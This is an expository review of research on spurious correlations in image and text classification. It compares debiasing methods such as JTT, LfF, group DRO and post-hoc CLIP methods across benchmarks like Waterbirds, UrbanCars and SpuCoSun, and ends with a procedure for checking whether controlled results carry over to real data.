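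These results also explain a disagreement about held-out data. In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues held out 5% of the training data, trained a class-balanced network on the rest and retrained its last layer on the held-out part. Both parts had the same group imbalance, yet on every benchmark except MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was higher than for class-balanced ERM on all the data:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
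|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | 72.6% | 66.3% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| Retraining on held-out data | 77.4% | 73.0% | 77.9% | 63.0% |

Hill and colleagues found no such benefit in 2025 when neither stage used class balancing. They argue that the earlier comparison favoured retraining because upsampling had weakened the ERM baseline on CelebA and CivilComments. This explains the 4.8-point gain on Waterbirds less well, but that gain is the best of four splits and the baseline's standard deviation was 3.2 points, so some of it may be chance.

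### Adding images from one group or from all of them

Comparing class and group subsampling on Waterbirds also tests, by accident, the effect of adding majority images. Class subsampling leaves about 1,057 majority and 56 minority images in each class, while group subsampling leaves 56 of each. Idrissi and colleagues found a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% with the extra majority images and 89.1% without them.

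Class subsampling did worse even though it had the same number of minority images and more bird images overall. This is consistent with the theory that majority images encourage a network to rely on the background and memorize the exceptions. The comparison covers only two settings, so it doesn't show whether the harm grows steadily or begins at a particular ratio.

Adding minority images has the opposite effect. LaBonte and colleagues compared ERM with and without half of the validation set added to the training data. On Waterbirds, this added about 600 images, roughly half of them minority images. The minority share of the training data rose from 5% to 10%, and worst-group accuracy rose from 72.4% to 81.6%.

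On CelebA, the added data had nearly the same mix as the training set and made it 6% larger. Worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 44.1% to 44.5%. On MultiNLI, adding 20% more data with the same mix raised worst-group accuracy from 67.4% to 69.1%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation between runs. These additions are too small to show how a much larger dataset with the same ratios would affect worst-group accuracy.

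Lee and colleagues varied the number of minority images in one dataset, BAR, which contains photographs of people performing different actions and has the setting as its spurious attribute. They kept 1,493 majority images in the training set and increased the minority images from 13 to 76 and then 370. ERM's minority accuracy rose from 64.8% to 82.7% and then 90.5%.

LfF was within 1.3 points of ERM at all three sizes, although it beat ERM by up to 32 points on Colored-MNIST. For BAR, both methods started from a pretrained network. Pretraining may have made the actions easier to recognize, so that ERM relied less on the setting. No run without pretraining is available for comparison.

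### Which results recur and which reverse

The most consistent result is that ERM does worse on minority images as they become rarer. This happened in every image dataset that Nam and colleagues and Lee and colleagues tested, with different networks and tuning rules. Their Colored-MNIST results also agree closely, even though the later study used a quarter fewer images. At the four minority shares both studies tested, balanced accuracy differs by at most 4.6 points for ERM and 2.2 points for LfF.

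LfF's advantage over ERM is less consistent. On Colored-MNIST, LfF falls behind at a share of 0.20, which the 2020 tests couldn't have revealed because they covered only shares at which it does well. One likely reason is that the first network learns more of the minority images when they are common, so its errors no longer identify them. The better results with a small first network on BFFHQ fit this explanation. If the explanation is right, a method that is given group labels, such as group DRO, should also keep its advantage at higher shares, but neither study ran group DRO above 0.05.

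Group balancing on MultiNLI raised worst-group accuracy from 64.7% to 70.8% in 2023, while the 2025 experiment found a decline near equality. Both results could be correct, because the 2023 comparison starts from the natural ratios, which are below 0.03 in two of the three classes. Accuracy could rise from there, peak at an intermediate ratio and then fall. With equal groups, half of the sentence pairs contain a negation, far more than in the test set, and the group with the lowest accuracy may change. Accuracies for each group at each ratio would show whether these changes occur.

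The reversal at higher shares matters for the datasets of Li and colleagues because the minority shares in their equal-class series are close to or above the range where LfF lost its advantage. They run from 0.10 to 0.31 in Controlled-Waterbirds and from 0.09 to 0.17 in CIFAR10-MNIST. BiasEnsemble, which like BAM amplifies bias in its first stage, also had minority accuracy 1.6 to 2.4 points lower than ERM on Colored-MNIST, BFFHQ and Waterbirds at a minority share of 0.20. BAM differs in other ways and may not have this problem. Running ERM on the same 14 settings would show whether it does.

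## Judging whether a controlled result carries over to real data

Suppose that a debiasing method's gain over ordinary training (ERM) falls from 10 points to 2 as the minority share in Controlled-Waterbirds rises from 0.05 to 0.30. Anyone who wants to use the method on other photographs has two separate questions: whether the change in minority share caused the fall, and whether the same fall would occur on other data.

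The first question depends on the design of the experiment, including whether the total number of images, the test set and the tuning stayed the same. It cannot be answered from the BAM runs, for example, because they have no ERM baseline. The second question depends on whether the effect of the ratio changes with the factors the experiment held constant, which even a perfectly designed experiment cannot show.

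Whether a controlled result carries over to real data also depends on how precise the claim is. The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over than its size. For instance, LfF lost its advantage over ERM at a minority share between 0.02 and 0.05 on BFFHQ, but between 0.05 and 0.20 on Colored-MNIST.

Colored-MNIST, Controlled-Waterbirds and CIFAR10-MNIST share four features that real datasets often lack:

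- They have one spurious attribute with two values, and the experimenter knows what it is.
- Networks learn that attribute easily.
- The experimenter can change the attribute without changing the object.
- They have only two classes.

### Spurious attributes that networks learn slowly

*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) uses two versions of the SpuCoSun dataset to test the effect of how quickly networks learn a spurious attribute. The task is to classify scenes as recreational, residential, cultural or infrastructure, and the spurious attribute is an object made by an image generator. In the fast version, each class has one typical object, such as a golf ball for recreational scenes. In the slow version, each class has three, such as basketballs, golf balls and tennis balls, so networks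 take longer to learn the attribute.

The two versions have the same scenes and group sizes. In each class, the majority group has 98.5% of the training images and three minority groups have 0.5% each. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | How it identifies groups | Fast version | Slow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Does not identify them | 21.9 | 29.3 |
| JTT | Errors of a first network | 63.5 | 55.8 |
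| SPARE | Clusters in a first network's early outputs | 66.3 | 62.2 |
| EIIL | Search based on a first network's errors | 64.4 | 65.9 |
| Group balancing | Group labels | 64.4 | 69.9 |
| Group DRO | Group labels | 64.7 | 65.5 |

The slow attribute hurt ERM less, but it also made JTT less useful. JTT's gain over ERM fell from 41.6 to 26.5 points, while the gain from group balancing hardly changed (42.5 and 40.6 points). Joshi and colleagues found that methods without group labels mistook more minority images for majority images in the slow version. Their explanation is that the first network already relies partly on core features early in training, so its errors no longer identify the minority groups. EIIL was an exception because its accuracy did not fall.

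This comparison changes only the spurious object, so it is good evidence that a method's response to a given ratio depends on how quickly networks learn the attribute. BAM also relies on a first network's errors, so its results on backgrounds and simple digits may be better than they would be on an attribute that networks learn more slowly. However, the study did not test BAM.

### A second spurious attribute

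*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two spurious attributes. Each image shows a car on an urban or rural background, with an object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, the background matches the car type 95% of the time, and so does the object.

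The two attributes vary independently within each class, so both match the car in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 10 of the roughly 4,000 training images per class. An experimenter who records only the background would measure a minority share of 5% and miss this much rarer group.

The next table shows how many points accuracy drops when one or both attributes don't match the car. The drop is measured from average accuracy on data with the same proportions as the training data.

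| Method | Attribute labels in training | Background doesn't match | Object doesn't match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | Background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| JTT, first stage of one pass | None | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first stage of two passes | None | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

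Correcting for one attribute made group DRO rely more on the other, a trade-off that cannot appear in a dataset with only one attribute. JTT had the same problem, and the length of its first stage determined which attribute it corrected. After one pass through the data, the first network's predictions matched the background on 82.6% of validation images and the object on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%.

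Insufficient tuning explains part of the poor performance. Joshi and colleagues tried 16 combinations of settings per method on UrbanCars and improved worst-group accuracy by an average of 23 points over the published results. ERM still reached only 56.8% and JTT 68.3%, compared with 82.7% for group balancing. They used labels for both attributes to choose the settings, so their results don't cover the common case where a practitioner knows about only one.

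Natural photographs can also contain several spurious attributes. Li, Evtimov and colleagues noticed that many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, have a watermark. Adding a similar watermark to all the validation images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The evidence for a trade-off is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. When they trained the network to rely less on texture, the watermark's effect on carton accuracy grew from 30 to 36 points, but each class has only 50 validation images, so the six-point difference is three images.

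### Attributes that are hard to separate from the object

In a synthetic dataset, an experimenter can recolour a digit, replace the scenery behind a bird or join a vehicle to a different digit without changing the object itself. This isn't possible in CelebA, because changing the gender of a face changes the face. The simple construction of synthetic datasets may also make minority images easier to find than in real data.

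Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied scores that researchers use to pick a small training subset. Some scores measure how far an image's features lie from a typical example. These distance scores helped identify minority images on Colored-MNIST and, to a lesser extent, on Waterbirds. They did little better than chance on UrbanCars, MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) and CivilComments.

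Average precision is high when minority images rank near the top. Ranking images by distance from the class centre gave an average precision of 5.2% on UrbanCars, where a random ranking gives 5.0%, and 35.0% on MetaShift, where a random ranking gives 30.4%. UrbanCars also consists of objects pasted onto backgrounds, so pasting alone doesn't make minority images easy to find. The difference may come from how simple the core and spurious features are.

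Scores based on a trained network's errors or uncertainty did better than chance on all five datasets. But finding minority examples did not always make them useful for training. Dharmasiri and colleagues trained networks on the 40% of examples with the largest prediction errors and on a random 40%, keeping the classes balanced as far as possible. These are the worst-group accuracies in percent, with UrbanCars using only the object as its spurious attribute:

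| Training subset | Colored-MNIST | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | MetaShift | CivilComments | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.0 | 58.2 | 52.0 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 58.9 |
| Largest errors | 87.2 | 74.6 | 54.0 | 78.5 | 63.0 | 38.3 |
| Difference | +25.2 | +16.4 | +2.0 | +4.7 | −14.4 | −20.6 |

Concentrating on examples with large errors worked well on Colored-MNIST and Waterbirds but did considerable harm on CivilComments and CelebA, which tests on only the first two datasets would have missed. One likely reason for the harm is that mislabelled and very unusual examples also tend to have large errors. JTT and BAM keep the remaining examples as well, so the problem may affect them less.

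Generated photographs offer a compromise between control and realism. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2025) used a text-to-image model to make about 152,000 realistic pictures, then removed unsuitable ones with a captioning model. Because the model generates the object and its surroundings together, the images have no edges from pasting an object onto a background. The benchmark has three levels of difficulty and two kinds of correlation, one linking each class to its own background and the other linking groups of classes to groups of backgrounds. Lynch and colleagues report that leading methods for improving worst-group accuracy perform poorly on it, so a benchmark with a controlled correlation can still be difficult.

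### More classes and groups

Joshi and colleagues also compared datasets with different numbers of classes and groups. The last column below shows the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, averaged over their eight debiasing methods.

| Dataset | Classes | Groups | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 6.9 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 12.7 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 13.0 |
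| SpuCoSun, slow version | 4 | 16 | 15.1 |

The gap is larger in datasets with more groups, but the number of groups may not be the cause. The datasets also differ in their images and minority shares, and experiments on the two SpuCo datasets used a different pretrained network from the others. Joshi and colleagues call a controlled test of these numbers "fundamentally impossible", because changing them also changes other properties, such as how quickly networks learn each feature.

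Part of the increase comes from measurement noise. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group, so even if all 16 groups had a true accuracy of 70%, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 65% on average.

The number of classes made little difference to the gap when there were eight groups, but it changed the correlation between worst-group and average accuracy across methods. This correlation was close to zero on UrbanCars and strongly negative on SpuCoAnimals. In a dataset with many classes, a method that improves worst-group accuracy may therefore reduce accuracy on the other groups more than a two-class experiment suggests.

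### How far benchmarks agree on the best method

A ranking of methods from one controlled dataset is unlikely to hold everywhere if the best method differs between benchmarks. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published for many methods. Results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA and negatively correlated with those on NICO++. Last-layer retraining (DFR) was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++.

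The standard deviation between methods was 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++, so the disagreement isn't due to all methods scoring about the same on one of the benchmarks.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

1. **ERM failure.** A model trained with ERM should be much less accurate on some groups than on others.
2. **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
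3. **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. They train one model with ERM and another with a loss that gives rare groups more weight, then compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct labels in the worst test group:

K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ERM model) ].

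A high K means the spurious correlation makes the task much harder for ERM. Unlike mutual information, K depends on how easily the model learns the object and the attribute. On Waterbirds, adding noise to the backgrounds lowered K and adding noise to the birds raised it, even though neither change affects the group counts.

The table shows their results for ten benchmarks. The two spread columns give standard deviations in percentage points. Convergent validity measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows, so higher is better.

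| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups under ERM | Spread across methods | Convergent validity | Requirements failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | All three |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 | Convergent validity |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 | Convergent validity |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 | None |
| Colored-MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 | None |
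| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 | None |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 | None |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 | None |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 | None |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | None |

The case against ImageNetBG, a set of images of objects in nine broad categories, is the clearest because ERM does about equally well on all of its groups, leaving little for a debiasing method to fix. The case against MultiNLI is less certain. Only two of the benchmarks used by Bell and colleagues contain text, so MultiNLI's convergent validity score must depend largely on comparisons with image benchmarks, even though they warn that K isn't comparable between image and text models.

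Colored-MNIST passes, which is encouraging for controlled data. But the best method reached only 71.1% on it, just under the 75% limit for the version with 25% label noise, so this is probably not the kind of Colored-MNIST that Li and colleagues used for BAM.

Datasets with identical group counts can still differ in difficulty. For anyone matching ratios, the most useful comparison is Citybirds and Animals vs. Plants, which Bell and colleagues built with exactly the same group counts as Waterbirds. Citybirds puts the birds in front of urban or rural scenes, and its K is 1.32, the same as Waterbirds. In Animals vs. Plants, the spurious attribute is whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe. A simple classifier using a pretrained network's features couldn't predict this attribute better than chance, and the dataset's K is only 0.22.

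They advise practitioners to calculate K for their own data, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that does best on it. They tested this advice by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the practitioner's data. They compared it with choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks (group DRO) or over only the valid ones (resampling). The table gives the worst-group accuracies in percent.

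| Dataset | Closest benchmark | Best over all benchmarks | Best over valid benchmarks | Best on closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | 71.8 | 74.2 | 74.0 |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Colored-MNIST | Waterbirds | 70.8 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| MetaShift | Colored-MNIST | 75.9 | 80.0 | 72.3 |
| NICO++ | MetaShift | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
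| Waterbirds | Citybirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
| Dollar Street (household objects) | NICO++ | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| Average | | 71.5 | 72.3 | 71.8 |

Choosing by the closest benchmark gave the best result on five datasets, but it tied on NICO++ and won by about a point or less on the other four. Choosing by all the valid benchmarks did slightly better on average. The largest failure was on MetaShift, the only case where Colored-MNIST was used to choose a method for natural photographs. The method chosen was LISA, which blends pairs of training images, and it scored 7.7 points below resampling. The two datasets' values of K were not very close (0.80 and 0.18), so choosing by the closest benchmark may work better when a closer match is available.

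### Results from large pretrained models

Many experiments on imbalance ratios use small networks or train larger ones on the biased data. A common alternative is to keep a large pretrained model fixed and train only a linear classifier on its features. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, did this with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They tested methods that alter CLIP's features after pretraining, which differ from retraining methods such as JTT and BAM.

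They classified images in two ways, by training a linear classifier on the image features and by comparing each image's features with those of a written description of each class. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The minority share was 0.01 for BAR, 0.005 for BFFHQ and 0.05 for Waterbirds.

| Method | UrbanCars, written descriptions | UrbanCars, linear classifier | BAR, linear classifier | BFFHQ, linear classifier | Waterbirds, linear classifier |
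|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.0 | 38.7 | 70.4 | 78.0 | 73.7 |
| RoboShot | 0.0 | 8.1 | 54.9 | 56.0 | 63.6 |
| FairerCLIP | 58.1 | 8.1 | 16.8 | 42.4 | 60.9 |
| PRISM | 1.6 | 3.2 | 81.7 | 83.2 | 64.8 |
| PRISM-mini | 6.5 | 11.3 | 57.8 | 57.2 | 70.6 |

On UrbanCars, all four methods, when followed by a linear classifier, had worst-group accuracy at least 27 points below the 38.7% baseline without debiasing. The accuracies are multiples of 1/62, so the worst group probably had 62 test images. With 62 images, the standard error of the baseline is about 6 points, which is far too small to explain the gap.

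FairerCLIP beat the plain linear classifier when it used written descriptions, and so did another method, SEM, which scored 61.3%. Mertia and colleagues' new method reached 81.2% with either kind of classifier.

RoboShot and PRISM use a language model to guess the spurious attributes from the class names. The model is unlikely to guess an object that a dataset's builder pasted beside a car, so artificial correlations may make such methods look worse than they are. But the difficulty of guessing explains only part of the failure. When Mertia and colleagues named both attributes for PRISM, its accuracy with a linear classifier rose to 17.7%, still less than half the baseline. All four methods also fell short on Waterbirds, where the background is much easier to guess.

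Worst-group accuracy depended heavily on the pretrained model. In single runs on UrbanCars without debiasing, it was 38.7% with CLIP, 62.9% with SigLIP and 80.7% with DINOv3. The new method added 45 points to CLIP's result but only 3 to DINOv3's. A debiasing method that greatly improves results with one model may add little with another that already does well without it.

The ratio can also have a smaller effect when the model is frozen. On BFFHQ, the linear classifier's worst-group accuracy rose from 78% to 92% as the minority share increased from 0.005 to 0.05. In the study by Lee and colleagues, ERM's minority accuracy rose from 49% to 80% over the same range. One plausible reason is that the biased data can't change a frozen model's features, though the studies also differ in other ways.

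Results from small or older networks therefore need retesting on the model someone plans to use, with a plain linear classifier as the baseline. The new study didn't test JTT or BAM, so it doesn't show that they would fail on such a model.

Mertia and colleagues also changed the class ratio in UrbanCars from 50:50 to 70:30 and 90:10 while keeping the spurious correlations the same. With a linear classifier, their method scored 83.9%, 80.7% and 80.6%. They ran each setting once and didn't repeat the baseline at the new ratios, so these results can't show whether the method's gain depends on class imbalance.

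### What a controlled result can settle by itself

A controlled experiment can still refute a general claim despite these limits. For example, the claim that a method helps at any imbalance ratio also covers controlled datasets, so one failure there disproves it, provided that the tuning was fair and the failure is larger than the noise. A success is weaker evidence, because the method could still fail with an attribute that is learned more slowly, a second attribute or more classes.

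Experimenters can also use controlled data to find the imbalance ratio at which a method fails. They can vary the ratio in small steps while keeping the total number of images and their difficulty constant. Few real datasets have enough minority images for this. The exact ratio may not carry over to real data, but practitioners can use it to choose which ratios to test there.

### A procedure for testing a result on real data

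A practitioner can check the direction of an effect in four steps. The example here is a real dataset with two classes of 4,000 photographs each and one suspected spurious attribute.

Labeling the attribute in a random sample from each class gives an estimate of the group counts. If 50 of 500 images sampled from a class of 4,000 belong to the minority group, the minority share is about 0.10 and the class has about 400 minority images, with a standard error of about 50. The same sample may also reveal a second attribute that is correlated with the class.

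**2. The next step is to match the counts in a controlled dataset.** CIFAR10-MNIST has enough photographs for 3,600 majority and 400 minority images in each class. Controlled-Waterbirds doesn't, but it can keep the same ratio with 900 and 100. An ERM model is then trained on each dataset, real and controlled, to compare the gaps between majority and minority accuracy. If the gaps are very different, the spurious attributes are probably not equally easy to use, as with Citybirds and Animals vs. Plants. Adding noise to the background or the object can bring the controlled dataset closer to the real one.

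**3. Resample the real data at several ratios.** This step requires group labels for every image used. Set aside 100 images from each group for testing and 50 for validation, which leaves about 250 minority images per class. Then build training sets of 1,000 images per class:

| Minority images per class | Majority images per class | Minority share |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 975 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 950 | 0.05 |
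| 100 | 900 | 0.10 |
| 250 | 750 | 0.25 |

The total number of images and the class sizes stay fixed, and Controlled-Waterbirds has enough images for the same four settings. A researcher can then run ERM and the debiasing method on both series with the same pretrained model and tuning budget.

The choice of images also affects the result, so it helps to draw them at random and repeat each setting with several draws. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that small training sets made of the hardest images in each group gave lower worst-group accuracy than randomly chosen sets with the same group counts.

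**4. Comparing the direction of the effect.** A method's gain at each ratio is its worst-group accuracy minus ERM's. The directions match if this gain rises with the minority share in both the controlled and the real series, or falls in both. The trend in the real data also has to be larger than the variation between draws and the error from the limited test set, because pure noise would match the controlled direction about half the time.

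Bell and colleagues made a similar comparison when they checked K. They strengthened the spurious correlation in Waterbirds by compositing new images and in CelebA by subsampling real ones, keeping the total number of images constant. K rose in both datasets, so the direction of the effect carried over from composited images to natural photographs.

If the controlled and real results agree in direction, the controlled series can suggest what to expect at ratios the real data cannot provide, but not how large the gain will be. If they disagree, the practitioner should rely on the real data. Adding a second attribute to the controlled dataset, or making the existing attribute harder to learn, may then show why the results differ.
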